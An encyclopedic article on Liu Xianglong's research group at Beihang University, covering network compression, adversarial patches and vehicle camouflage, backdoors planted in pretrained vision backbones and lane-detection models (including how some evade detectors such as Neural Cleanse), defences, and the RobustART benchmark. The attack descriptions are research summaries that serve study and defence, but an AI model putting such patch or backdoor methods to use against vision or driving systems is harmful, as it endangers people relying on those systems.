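# Liu Xianglong's group at Beihang University: adversarial robustness and large-model safety

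## The group, its institutions and its work on compressing networks

Liu Xianglong, who publishes in English as Xianglong Liu, is a professor of computer science at Beihang University in Beijing. He leads a research group that studies how machine-learning systems fail under deliberate attack and how to test for such failures before a system is used. The group began with image recognition, where it designed printed patches that stop a classifier from recognising a road sign or a product at an automatic checkout. It has since built a robustness benchmark, RobustART, and a testing platform, Chongming. It has also moved on to language models, models that take both images and text, and AI agents.

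The group's second line of work is shrinking neural networks so that they run on cheaper hardware. Liu (2021) put both lines under "trustworthy deep learning" in the speaker's note to a set of lecture slides. The same people also work on both.

### Members and laboratories

Liu did his doctorate under the Beihang computer scientist Wei Li and spent part of it at Columbia University with Shih-Fu Chang, according to a copy of his homepage in the web index NetAtlas. His early interests included fast search of large image collections. He is now a professor, a vice-dean, and deputy director of the State Key Laboratory of Complex & Critical Software Environment, according to his staff page.

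An undated project description from the group's earlier years, Beihang University DIG Lab's *项目简介* ("Project introduction"), lists Liu, then an associate professor, with two doctoral students, three master's students and two undergraduates. They were to evaluate AI algorithms for an open-source AI community. They planned quality standards for function, security and reliability, as well as tools to trace how a model reaches a decision, with demonstrations in image classification, sentiment analysis and speech recognition. The group's programme thus included testing well before it took up language models.

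The two doctoral students were Aishan Liu and Jiakai Wang, and both still publish with Liu Xianglong. Aishan Liu finished in 2021 under Wei Li and Liu Xianglong, after stays with Dacheng Tao at the University of Sydney and Dawn Song at Berkeley, and is now an associate professor at Beihang. Wang works at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory. Tianlin Li, another associate professor in the team, was previously a research fellow at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Zonghao Ying is the first author of the group's March 2026 report on the AI agent OpenClaw. Haotong Qin is the first author of several of the compression papers described below.

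That OpenClaw report, *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026), is also the best recent source for the researchers' affiliations. It lists Ying, Tianlin Li and Aishan Liu at the State Key Laboratory of Complex & Critical Software Environment, Wang at Zhongguancun Laboratory, and Liu Xianglong at both. Another author, Hainan Li, belongs to the Institute of Dataspace, part of the Hefei Comprehensive National Science Center in Anhui province.

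Older papers and homepages use a different laboratory name, the State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment. China's planning commission decided to establish that laboratory in 1988, construction began in 1992 and it passed national acceptance in 1995, according to Beihang University's *State Key Laboratory of software development environment* (2014). Its remit covered software broadly, and the research directions listed in Beihang University's *State Key Laboratory of Software Development Environment* (2017) include software theory, very large data collections and the Internet of Things, but not attacks on AI.

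Liu still used the old name in July 2021. By 1 March 2024, Beihang University's own list, *State Key Laboratories* (2024), had replaced it with the new one. The change therefore probably happened between those dates, though some members' homepages kept the old name for longer. It looks like a renaming or a reorganisation, since the same researchers moved from one affiliation to the other, but the exact date and the formal relation between the two laboratories remain unclear.

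### Partners, funding and standing abroad

The tie to Zhongguancun Laboratory is institutional as well as personal. Beihang University describes itself as "Deputy Director" of the laboratory in its account of its School of Cyber Science and Technology, and reports that the two jointly train master's and doctoral students. Liu and Wang jointly supervise at least one engineering doctorate under such an arrangement. The link to Hefei is weaker, since a shared author on the OpenClaw report shows collaboration but not a standing partnership.

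Dacheng Tao, a computer-vision researcher, is a longer-standing partner. Tao hosted Aishan Liu in 2020 and co-authored a 2022 paper, listed on ML Anthology's *Liu, Xianglong* page, on patches that help a model recognise objects. Beihang University also lists Tao as a co-author of a 2026 paper on attacks against image generators.

Liu Xianglong has held a grant from the Excellent Young Scientists Fund of the National Natural Science Foundation of China, and Beijing's Nova Program selected him in 2019. Tencent supported an internship for Aishan Liu the same year. This support went to individuals, so it doesn't show the group's total budget.

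Beihang began in 1952 as an aeronautics college. It belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, as do six other universities that many outside observers believe work closely with the Chinese military. Beihang has been under United States export controls since 2001. Iowa State University's *Universities on Lists of Parties of Concern* (2022) dates the first notice on it to 14 May of that year. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defines the US Entity List as covering organisations that the government reasonably believes are involved in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved.

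As of April 2026, exporters needed a licence to send Beihang any item covered by the US export regulations, and officials applied a presumption of denial, according to the screening service Base's *Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics (BUAA)* (2026). The entry covers the university as a whole, including its institutes in Hangzhou, Hefei, Shenzhen and other cities, so it doesn't show what Liu's group does.

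The group has been less visible in surveys of AI safety than its output might suggest. Concordia AI, an organisation that follows AI safety in China, identified eleven key research groups in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The groups it names when explaining its selection are at universities such as Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan, at Shanghai AI Lab, and at companies including ByteDance; none is at Beihang. Each group needed a researcher among the last two or three authors of at least three papers on frontier AI safety between April 2023 and May 2024. Concordia AI counted almost only work on large models and left out safety research on smaller ones, so a laboratory known for its work on image classifiers would do badly, however good its papers were.

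### Attacks, defences and how to count them

Most of the group's work builds on the adversarial example. Take an image x that a model f labels correctly as y. The attacker looks for a change d, too small for a person to notice, that makes the model give a different answer. Written as an optimisation problem, the attacker's task is to

maximise L(f(x + d), y) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse, and e is the limit on the size of the change. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value.

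The usual explanation for why a tiny change can fool a network starts from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by e, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the total moves by e times the sum of the absolute weights. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, here scaled to run from 0 to 1. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and e is 0.01, the total moves by about 15, although no value changes by more than one percent of its range.

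The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in 2014, applies this reasoning to any network. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and sets d to e times the gradient's sign. Liu illustrated the method with its inventors' result on a simple logistic-regression classifier, whose error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 percent. Projected gradient descent, a stronger but slower attack, repeats the step many times and moves the image back within the bound whenever it goes outside. Both are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can see the model's parameters. A black-box attacker can use only the model's answers, or attack a substitute model and hope that the same image also fools the original.

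Adversarial training turns the attack into a defence. The trainer picks the parameters θ that

minimise the average, over the training data, of [ max L(f_θ(x + d), y) over ‖d‖ ≤ e ].

The inner part is the attack, and the outer part is ordinary training on whatever the attack produces. If the attack takes ten gradient steps, every training step needs ten extra passes through the network, so the method takes a lot of computation. It also gives no guarantee outside the bound. An adversarial patch can change a small area of the picture by any amount, and a model trained against faint noise across the whole picture may have no defence against it. Liu's slides therefore give a second definition, which covers both cases by requiring that people still recognise the altered input for what it is.

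A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model during training. It appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, so an ordinary accuracy test on clean inputs will miss it. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse.

Researchers report most of these attacks by attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that succeed. In safety tests of language models, ASR is the share of responses that a human or machine judge rates unsafe. An ASR of 90 percent therefore means little unless the reader knows the bound, how much the attacker could see, and who or what judged the responses.

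### Compressing networks

A neural network consists mostly of numbers called weights, which developers often store with 16 or 32 bits each. Quantization stores them with fewer bits, and binarization uses just one, enough to record only a plus or minus sign. A scale factor shared by many weights makes this workable. In *XNOR-Net*, Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016) replaced a weight vector w with a × sign(w), where a is the mean of the weights' absolute values.

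That value of a minimises the squared error. For n weights, the error is the sum of the squared weights, minus 2a times the sum of their absolute values, plus n × a². Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the mean absolute weight.

If w = (0.6, −0.2, 0.9, −0.7), the absolute values add up to 2.4, so their average, a, is 0.6 and the compressed vector is (0.6, −0.6, 0.6, −0.6). The squared errors are 0, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.01, for a total of 0.26. Most of the error comes from the smallest weight, which the method triples. The four weights used to take 128 bits and now take four, plus the shared scale. If the network's internal signals are binary too, the hardware can replace most multiplications with simple bit operations.

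The group's papers address the problems caused by binarizing a whole network. One problem is that the signs can carry very little information. If nearly all the weights in a layer are positive, nearly all of them become the same value. Another is that the sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient can't be used to adjust the weights during training. Qin, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2020) addressed both problems in *Forward and Backward Information Retention for Accurate Binary Neural Networks*, which introduced IR-Net. They centred the weights before taking signs, so that about half came out negative, and replaced the sign function's gradient with that of a smooth curve that moves closer to the true step as training goes on. With one-bit weights and signals, the image classifier ResNet-18 reached 58.1 percent accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark, against roughly 70 percent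 at full precision.

The first problem recurred in the attention scores of language models. BERT, Google's 2018 text model, uses these scores to weigh the words of a sentence against one another. The scores are always positive, so reducing them to their signs makes every word equally important to every other. In *BiBERT*, Qin, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) instead used a threshold, which sets some scores to one and the rest to zero. Their model was 31.2 times smaller than the original, but much less accurate. Aishan Liu, whose field is adversarial attacks, co-wrote the paper.

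By 2023 there were many binarization methods but little agreement on how to compare them. *BiBench* (Qin, Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared eight of them on the same tests, including accuracy on corrupted images and speed on real chips. The tests on corrupted images are the most direct link between compression and the group's work on robustness.

Retraining a model with tens of billions of weights is too expensive for most laboratories, so the next step was to binarize a model that was already trained. In *BiLLM*, Huang, Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) binarized the few most important weights twice, the second time on the error left over from the first. In the example above, the leftover is (0, 0.4, 0.3, −0.1), with a mean absolute value of 0.2, and a second pass reduces the squared error from 0.26 to 0.10. They split the remaining weights into large and small groups, each with its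 own scale. Splitting the example this way, with −0.2 alone in the small group, leaves a squared error of about 0.05.

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, compressed to an average of 1.08 bits per weight, reached a perplexity of 8.41 on a standard text collection. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word. The uncompressed model scores about 3.3, so the compressed one still worked but predicted text considerably less well. The 1.08 bits exclude the storage needed to record which group each weight belongs to.

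Current work keeps a few more bits and tries to make fuller use of them. Beihang University lists *First-Order Error Matters*, by Zheng, Qin, Liu and colleagues, as a paper in the proceedings of the 2026 AAAI conference. It concerns methods that quantize weights in sequence and, after each step, adjust the weights not yet quantized to compensate for the error. These methods choose the adjustment by estimating how the loss will change. They commonly drop the first-order term, the gradient, because it should be close to zero in a fully trained model.

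Each adjustment moves the remaining weights away from their trained values, where the gradient is close to zero. Suppose the loss for a single weight is the square of its distance from its trained value, and earlier adjustments have pushed it 0.1 too high. Moving it back by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.01, but an estimate that leaves out the gradient predicts a rise of 0.01. Zheng and colleagues include the gradient, which they estimate with little computation from the distance between the current weights and the original ones.

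## Attacks on vision systems and defences against them

An attacker who edits an image file can set every pixel the model receives, but one working in the physical world can change only the object. Printers get some colours wrong, the camera's distance and angle are unknown, and the light varies, so a faint perturbation that depends on exact pixel values rarely works. Researchers therefore use visible patterns for physical attacks and optimise them for their average effect over many simulated conditions.

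Write A(x, p, t) for the image x with the pattern p added under conditions t, such as a certain size, angle and brightness. The attacker's task is to choose the p that will

maximise the average of L(f(A(x, p, t)), y) over all t.

Expectation over transformation means choosing the pattern that works best on average across different viewing conditions. Suppose one pattern cuts a model's confidence in the right answer to 5 percent from straight ahead but leaves it at 90 percent from four other angles, while a second pattern cuts it to 40 percent from all five. An attacker who tests only the frontal view will choose the first pattern, but averaging over all five angles gives 73 percent for the first and 40 percent for the second. The second is therefore the better choice, and it is far more likely to work on a passing camera.

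Averaging also makes the search harder, because each random change in conditions pushes the optimiser in a slightly different direction. In *DynamicPAE*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on YOLOv5-s, a small object detector, using average precision, which is high when the detector finds most of the people in the pictures and raises few false alarms. With the patch's size, position and angle fixed, 32 steps of projected gradient descent cut the score from 79 to 11.5 percent. When these varied at random, 2,048 steps only cut it to 27 percent. The second test also used harder pictures, so the random changes explain only part of the difference.

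### Patches and camouflage

At the AAAI conference in 2019, Aishan Liu, Liu Xianglong and colleagues presented Perceptual-Sensitive GAN (PS-GAN), which generates scrawl-like patches to fool self-driving systems. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one network generates images and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. Training the two against each other pushes the generator towards patches that look natural.

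A patch optimised on some kinds of object may fail on others. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Bias-based Universal Adversarial Patch Attack for Automatic Check-out*, sought a single patch that would work on almost any product at an automatic check-out, where a camera identifies the goods. Shop goods often carry stickers, so the patch would attract little notice. The main term in the objective is the model's probability for the right product minus its highest probability for any wrong one. The model misclassifies the product when this difference is negative, so the optimiser minimises its average over rotations and distortions.

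Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, so Liu and colleagues began their search for a patch with a texture blended from 200 images that were hard for the model to classify. They also replaced most of the photographs they would have needed with synthetic images that the model scored as extremely typical of each class. With 1,000 of these, the patch cut accuracy to 6.5 percent, a result that took about 2,000 photographs to match.

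The patch covered about 0.4 percent of the image. On products not used to train it, it reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-152 to 7.2 percent, compared with 31.6 percent for PS-GAN. It also worked well on the closely related ResNet-101, which had not been used to make it. On VGG-16, which has a different design, accuracy was still 73.7 percent, almost the same as with the older method AdvPatch. In these digital tests, averaging over distortions lowered accuracy from 30.7 to 22.3 percent, but averaging over rotations lowered it by only one percentage point.

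For the physical test, Liu and colleagues stuck printed patches on four products, photographed them from several angles and distances, and ran the pictures through the image recognition of the shopping platforms Taobao and JD. Accuracy fell from 100 to 56.25 percent on Taobao and from 95 to 55 percent on JD. These were working commercial systems whose internals the researchers couldn't see, so the result is stronger evidence of a practical risk than a test on a research model would be. But neither is a check-out system, and 80 photographs of four products are a small sample. The paper also reports no physical comparison with a plain sticker, which might cause some errors by covering part of a label.

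Camouflage for a whole vehicle has to work from every side. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack*, also wanted it to fool models that they had not used in designing it. They reasoned that different models tend to base their answers on the same parts of an image. An attention map shows which parts these are, and the key term in the objective breaks up the map's bright regions. It is

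the average over regions k of G_k / (N − N_k),

where G_k is the sum of the attention values in region k, N_k is the region's number of pixels and N is the number in the whole map. In a map of 100 pixels, one region of 20 pixels with value 1 gives 20/80, or 0.25. Two separate regions of five pixels with value 0.5 give 2.5/95 each, so the average is about 0.03. A second term keeps the paint close to an ordinary picture, such as a smiley face, so that people won't find it suspicious.

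In the driving simulator CARLA, the camouflage cut ResNet-152's accuracy on the vehicle from 73.5 to 32.5 percent. When Wang and colleagues dropped the attention term and kept the one for ordinary appearance, accuracy still fell to 47.9 percent, so painting the car with a barely adversarial design accounts for more than half of the effect on this model. Across all four classifiers they tested, it accounts for only about 7 points of an average fall of 26, and two of the four were more accurate with that design than with the unpainted car.

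The physical test used a toy car and 144 photographs. The accuracy of the classifier Inception-V3 fell from 58.3 to 31.9 percent, but the score of the detector YOLOv5 fell only from 100 to 92.4. The researchers left tests on a full-size vehicle to future work.

A printed pattern can't change when the scene does. Hu and colleagues trained a network to look at the current scene and generate a new pattern for it, which a screen could then display. At first the noisy feedback described above made the generator settle on nearly the same pattern for every scene. They solved this by giving it an easier task alongside the attack, which was to blend in with the background. Apart from a scaling factor, the new objective is to minimise

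λ × (attack loss) + (1 − λ) × (visibility loss),

where the attack loss is low when the detector misses its target and the visibility loss measures how much the patch changes the picture. During training λ varies between 0 and 1, which gives the generator a clearer signal about how its output should depend on the scene. With the detector Faster R-CNN as the target, adding the second task lowered average precision under attack from 65.6 to 26.3 percent.

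In white-box tests on six detectors and two sets of photographs, average precision fell by a mean of 58.8 points, about twice as much as with fixed patches. Each pattern took about 12 milliseconds to generate. RT-DETR-L, a newer detector, was the most robust: at the same setting, its score on one set of photographs fell only from 94.2 to 75.6 percent. In a three-dimensional simulation, a fixed patch from the rival method AdvReal succeeded 98.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the best version of DynamicPAE, but AdvReal had the advantage of training in that simulation. The physical system was a prototype with a laptop, a camera and a display, which Hu and colleagues documented mainly with pictures and videos.

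They also tried NAPGuard, a model that looks for adversarial patches in an image. It scored about 0.98 out of 1 on two older kinds of patch, but on patterns made to fool the detector YOLOv8-n it scored 0.66 at the strongest attack setting and 0.20 at a weaker one. The weaker patterns still cut YOLOv8-n's average precision from 86 to 59 percent. For patterns aimed at YOLOv5-s, the paper gives NAPGuard's score at the strongest setting as 0.95 in the text and 0.83 in a table, so it is unclear how well the defence worked there.

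### Backdoors

Many developers download a vision model that someone else trained on a large image collection and adapt it to their own task. Often they freeze the downloaded part, the backbone, and train only new layers on top. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, planted a backdoor in a backbone trained to classify images and tested whether the backdoor would carry over to models that locate objects.

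Earlier backdoor attacks mostly trained a model to link a whole image, trigger and background included, with the attacker's chosen output. That link is of little use against object detectors, which classify small regions of an image. Liu and colleagues tied the output to the trigger alone and gave the trigger the texture of the target object, which was a banana in most tests. Poisoned images made up 0.1 percent of the training data.

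With the backbone frozen, the adapted detector detected a banana at the trigger in 88.2 percent of tests, while none of the seven older backdoors exceeded 9.4 percent. But when the user also retrained the later layers of the backbone, the rate fell below 20 percent after six passes through the data, and the researchers concluded that full retraining can remove the backdoor. When transferred to three-dimensional object detection for driving, the backdoor succeeded only 10 to 12 percent of the time.

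Two backdoor detection tools, Neural Cleanse and AEVA, missed this backdoor. Neural Cleanse gave the infected classifier an anomaly score of 1.93, just under its alarm threshold of 2, and gave a clean model 1.64. A slightly lower threshold would have caught the backdoor. AEVA gave the infected and clean models almost identical scores, far below its threshold, so adjusting the threshold wouldn't have helped.

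A backdoor in a driving system needs a trigger that works from a moving car. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022), by another team, used traffic cones as the trigger and included tests on physical vehicles. Zhang, Liu and colleagues repeated the cone attack on one lane-detection model in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2024), and found that its success rate fell from 94 to 55 percent when the cones were moved. Their own backdoor, BadLANE, responds to scattered brown pixels that look like mud on the road or the lens, whatever their shape or position. In the main test, the trigger made the model report every lane line 60 pixels to one side.

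On the same model, BadLANE's success rate averaged 92.8 percent over changes in trigger position, shape, viewpoint, size, light and weather. This rate is the share of lane points that land within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. On another model, PolyLaneNet, two older attacks scored about 53 percent under every condition, including the one they were trained for. This suggests that an attack can fail completely and still score about 53 percent, so BadLANE's 83 percent on that model is less impressive than it looks.

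The physical test is easier to interpret than the patch and camouflage tests above, because it measured what a vehicle did. Those tests scored pictures one at a time, and a car that misses an object in one frame may still detect it in the next. Zhang and colleagues drove a small robot car at 1 km/h along a straight track on an indoor model road, 20 times under each combination of trigger, camera angle and lighting. With mud stickers on the road or dirt on the lens, the robot left its lane in 75 to 95 percent of runs, compared with 5 to 10 percent on a clean road. However, driving a robot this slowly on a model road is very different from driving a car with several sensors in traffic.

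Retraining did much less against this backdoor. After 50 passes through clean data, the attack's success rate had fallen by only 7.4 percent. Pruning, which removes neurons to try to remove the backdoor, damaged normal driving before it stopped the attack. With 125 of 512 neurons gone, accuracy on clean pictures was 30 percent and the attack still succeeded 62 percent of the time. The lane model kept its original task during retraining, while the backbone in the banana test had to learn a new one, which may explain some of the difference. Neither defence used any knowledge of the trigger. A developer who suspected mud could retrain on muddy pictures with the correct lanes marked, which would be a harder test for the attack.

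### Defences

A defence may look strong only because the attack used to test it was weak. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that some published defences mainly hid the gradients that attackers rely on, and that attacks adapted to these defences could defeat them. A convincing test therefore needs an attacker who knows about the defence.

The group's earlier defences change how a model trains. *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation* (2019) addresses the heavy computation that adversarial training requires. Ordinary training already works backwards through the network to calculate how each layer affects the loss. The method uses this calculation to produce harmful noise for each hidden layer, stores it, and adds it to the layer's signals on the next forward pass. This trains the network to cope with internal disturbances using only clean images and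 almost no extra computation. However, attackers change the image itself, and resistance to noise in the hidden layers doesn't guarantee resistance to the changes they would choose.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, looked for the neurons that attacks affect most. A neuron's sensitivity is the amount by which its output differs between a clean image and its adversarial version. If one neuron's output goes from 2.0 to 2.1 and another's from 0.5 to 3.0, the second neuron is much more sensitive. They found that sensitive neurons contribute most to the model's predictions under attack, and proposed training that reduces this sensitivity.

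They also argued that adversarial training works by making neurons less sensitive. Adversarially trained models do have less sensitive neurons, but so, probably, does any model whose answers barely change under attack. Reducing the sensitivity directly and then attacking the model gives better evidence, provided the attacker can optimise against the new model.

A further weakness of adversarial training is that a model may resist attacks on its training images and still fail on attacked images it hasn't seen. Robust generalization is the ability to carry this resistance over to new images, and researchers measure it by the gap in accuracy between attacked training images and attacked new ones. A model that is right on 80 percent of the former and 50 percent of the latter has a gap of 30 points. A small gap isn't enough by itself, since a model that does equally badly on both sets also has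 a small gap.

*Exploring the Relationship between Architecture and Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022), which the group presented at the CVPR conference in 2023, compares 20 adversarially trained architectures under several kinds of attack. Transformers, which use attention to relate different parts of an image, often generalised better. The paper's theoretical explanation is that attention tends to produce sparser weights, with more of them at or near zero. If so, designers could aim for sparser weights, not just choose a transformer. The group's RobustART benchmark compares many more architectures.

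Wang, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Defensive Patches for Robust Recognition in the Physical World*, changed the object instead of the model. They put a printed border around a road sign, with a pattern that makes the sign's class easier for a model to recognise. The method is close to a patch attack in reverse, with the optimiser adjusting the border to raise the model's confidence in the right answer. It suits road signs because whoever installs a sign already knows its class.

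Wang and colleagues optimised one border on four models at once so that it would work for several. On a standard set of small images, this raised ResNet-50's accuracy under an adversarial patch from 53.5 to 70.8 percent. Borders made for a single model did badly on others. One made for VGG-16 lowered ResNet-50's accuracy under the same attack to 27.1 percent, and its accuracy on clean images from 94.7 to 84.0 percent. A border could therefore make a sign harder to read for a car that uses a vision model the border's designers hadn't considered.

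The physical test used 324 photographs of three kinds of sign on a campus, divided between the defensive border, a rival method and no defence. With an adversarial patch on the sign, the model was right in 8 of 27 photographs without a border and 17 of 27 with one. The border also improved results in snow and in bright light. These gains were on real objects, but each combination of sign, condition and method had only nine photographs.

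The test closest to an informed attack used 500 images and counted the optimisation steps needed to change the model's answer. The attack took more steps with the border in place, but the test didn't measure what share of attacks would succeed if the attacker kept going. An attacker could also copy the method, since a border that pushes a model towards "no entry" would probably do the same on a different sign.

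## Measuring robustness: RobustART, the Chongming platform and standards

Each of the attack papers above used its own models, pictures and settings, so a fall of 26 points in one isn't comparable to a fall of 59 in another. A benchmark fixes these choices and varies only the thing under study. Most robustness benchmarks before 2021 varied the defence. *RobustART* (Tang, Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) varied the network's architecture and the ordinary choices developers make when training it.

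Beihang University's DIG Lab listed the first author, Shiyu Tang, as a master's student in its project description. The co-authors included Dawn Song and Dacheng Tao. The group built the benchmark with SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company.

The September 2021 version of RobustART covered 44 human-designed architectures, and the final version, from January 2022, covers 49. More than 1,200 other networks come from neural architecture search, in which a program generates and compares many candidate designs. The group also tested more than ten training techniques, such as randomly altering the training images or adding extra ones. All the networks classify photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 kinds of object.

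### Three kinds of noise

RobustART uses "noise" for anything that changes the picture a model receives or makes it unusual. Adversarial noise is made deliberately, and the toolkit's methods for making it include the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. For projected gradient descent, it offers three measures of the size of a change: the largest change to any value, the sum of the absolute changes, and the square root of the sum of their squares.

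The size of a change to an input depends on how it is measured. Changing one value by 0.5 gives the same total change as changing fifty values by 0.01 each. But the first is fifty times bigger when measured by the largest single change, and about seven times bigger when measured by the square root of the sum of squared changes. A model that resists many faint changes may therefore still fail against a few large ones.

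The toolkit also includes AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts a picture as safe only if all of them fail. Suppose one attack fools a model on pictures 1 to 4 out of ten and another fools it on pictures 4 to 7. The model has 60 percent accuracy against each attack alone, but only three pictures survive both, so its combined accuracy is 30 percent, half of what a test with either attack alone would show.

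Natural noise covers bad weather, blur and unusual pictures that nobody designed as an attack. Here the group relied on four existing variants of ImageNet:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog and motion blur, at five strengths.
- ImageNet-P contains short sequences in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame.
- ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that are hard to classify.
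- ImageNet-O shows objects from outside the 1,000 classes, for which a good model should report low confidence.

These sets need different scores. Accuracy is enough for ImageNet-A. For ImageNet-P, the usual score is how often the model's answer flips between frames. For ImageNet-C, it is the mean corruption error, which for each kind of corruption is

(the model's error rates, added over five strengths) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

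AlexNet, a network from 2012, serves as a fixed reference. If a model's error rates under fog add up to 2.0 and AlexNet's to 3.2, the model scores 62.5 percent for fog. The final score is the average over all 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating that average.

ImageNet-A is a biased test for comparing architectures because its makers chose photographs that ResNet-50, a convolutional network, got wrong. ResNet-50 therefore does very badly on it, and similar networks are probably at a disadvantage too.

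System noise, the third kind, comes from the software around the model. A JPEG file doesn't store pixel values directly, and two decoders can reconstruct slightly different pictures from the same file. Resizing causes larger differences. If a row of four pixels with the values 10, 200, 10 and 200 is shrunk to two, a program that keeps every other pixel, starting with the first, gives 10 and 10, while one that averages neighbours gives 105 and 105. A developer may train a model with one program and a phone maker may run it with another, so the model receives pictures unlike those it was trained on, even without an attacker or bad weather. RobustART tests for this with an ImageNet variant called ImageNet-S.

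System noise is arguably the benchmark's most original part, since adversarial and natural noise already had established tests. It's also the easiest of the three to fix in a particular product, because the developer can often use the same decoder and resizing method for training and deployment. This is harder when a model has to run on chips from many manufacturers.

### What the comparison found

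Published models are a poor basis for comparing the robustness of architectures because their developers trained them differently. Image transformers usually get long training with heavy data augmentation, whereas many older convolutional networks got shorter, simpler training. If a transformer proves more robust, the reason could be its architecture or its training. Tang and colleagues therefore aligned the training settings and compared networks of similar size.

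They compared transformers with two other families. Convolutional networks slide small filters across the picture. MLP-Mixers use neither filters nor attention, and combine information across patches of the picture with simple fully connected layers. The ranking depended on the noise:

| Kind of noise | Most robust | Middle | Least robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | Transformers | MLP-Mixers | Convolutional networks |
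| Natural and system | Convolutional networks | Transformers | MLP-Mixers |

A company that chose its architecture on adversarial tests alone would thus pick a transformer, and might get a model that is less robust to fog or a new image decoder. A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences are. This matters most for adversarial tests, because a strong attack can reduce almost any ordinarily trained network to near-zero accuracy, so even the top-ranked architecture may be unsafe to use.

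Adversarial training made transformers and MLP-Mixers more robust to every kind of noise. In the September 2021 version, Tang and colleagues also wrote that it largely improved these models' accuracy on clean images, which is surprising because adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy. The final abstract keeps the robustness claim but omits the one about clean accuracy.

The third finding concerns small networks such as EfficientNet and MobileNet, which developers use on phones. The earlier version reported that making some of them larger or training them on extra data reduced their robustness. The final abstract makes the weaker claim that these steps didn't improve it.

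### How the findings have held up

RobustART's ranking of architectures is its least secure result. In late 2021, Bai, Mei, Yuille (also a co-author of RobustART) and Xie published *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, which also compared the two families under matched training. The study found that convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe resisted attacks about as well as transformers did, but that transformers did better on images unlike their training data. RobustART had found that transformers were more robust to attacks and convolutional networks to natural noise, so the two studies disagree on both points.

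They may both be right about the networks they trained. Training every network with the same recipe removes one source of unfairness, but the recipe may suit one family better than another. A fairer comparison would tune the training separately for each architecture, with equal compute for each. Doing this for dozens of networks on ImageNet would take a great deal of compute.

The architecture families may also be too broad to rank. In 2023 a team that again included Bai and Xie built convolutional networks that matched transformers on unfamiliar pictures, borrowing features such as cutting the picture into patches at the start and using larger filters. In *Robust Architectural Design Principles*, Peng and colleagues studied adversarial robustness and preferred a convolutional first stage to patches. That and other design changes raised accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet by 4 to 9 percentage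 points. They credit RobustART as the first comprehensive robustness benchmark of architectures and training techniques on variants of ImageNet, but they didn't repeat its experiments.

Dividing images into patches thus seems to help models handle unfamiliar images but make them more vulnerable to attack. This fits RobustART's more general finding that robustness to one kind of noise doesn't guarantee robustness to another, although the ranking of the model families is in doubt.

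The claim that adversarial training can help transformers outside adversarial tests has better support. In 2022 researchers at Google reported that a version of it, Pyramid Adversarial Training, raised a vision transformer's accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures by about 1.8 percentage points and improved its scores on several sets of unusual pictures. But they designed the method for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that standard adversarial training would do the same.

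In the group's later comparison of 20 adversarially trained architectures, described above, transformers did better in many cases. This agrees with RobustART's adversarial ranking, but some of the same researchers worked on both.

RobustART's large set of searched networks is only a sample, so it can't show which design in a given family is the most robust. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, by Jung and colleagues (2023), tested all 6,466 distinct networks in one search space, all trained the same way. Among networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20 to 41 percent. This is strong evidence for RobustART's basic premise that architecture matters. But the study used small networks and small images, so RobustART remains closer to the models that developers use.

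It is unclear whether anyone still maintains the benchmark. Tang and colleagues planned to keep developing it, but the last revision of the paper dates from January 2022. The installation instructions specify Python 3.6.9, and support for Python 3.6 ended in December 2021, so a new user would have to run old software or adapt the code. The architectures are also dated, and the benchmark covers only image classification.

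### The Chongming platform

RobustART is for research across many models, while Chongming (重明), also called AISafety, is a tool for testing one model at a time. The group named it after a bird in Chinese myth that fights off beasts and averts disasters. Its documentation, AISafety (2020), has separate parts for data, models, attacks, evaluation methods and defences.

To run a test, the user first chooses a built-in model or uploads their own, according to Beihang University DIG Lab. The user then chooses a dataset. The platform includes ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures in ten classes, and users can add others. After the user picks an attack or a type of corruption, the platform applies it, compares the model's answers before and after, calculates the scores and produces a report.

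Even a simple score such as the attack success rate depends on how it is defined. Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 pictures correctly, and an attack reduces that to 300 of the same 900, so accuracy falls by 60 points. The attack success rate is 67 percent (600 of 900) if it counts only pictures the model first got right, but 70 percent (700 of 1,000) if it counts every wrong answer after the attack. A shared platform at least scores different models by the same rule.

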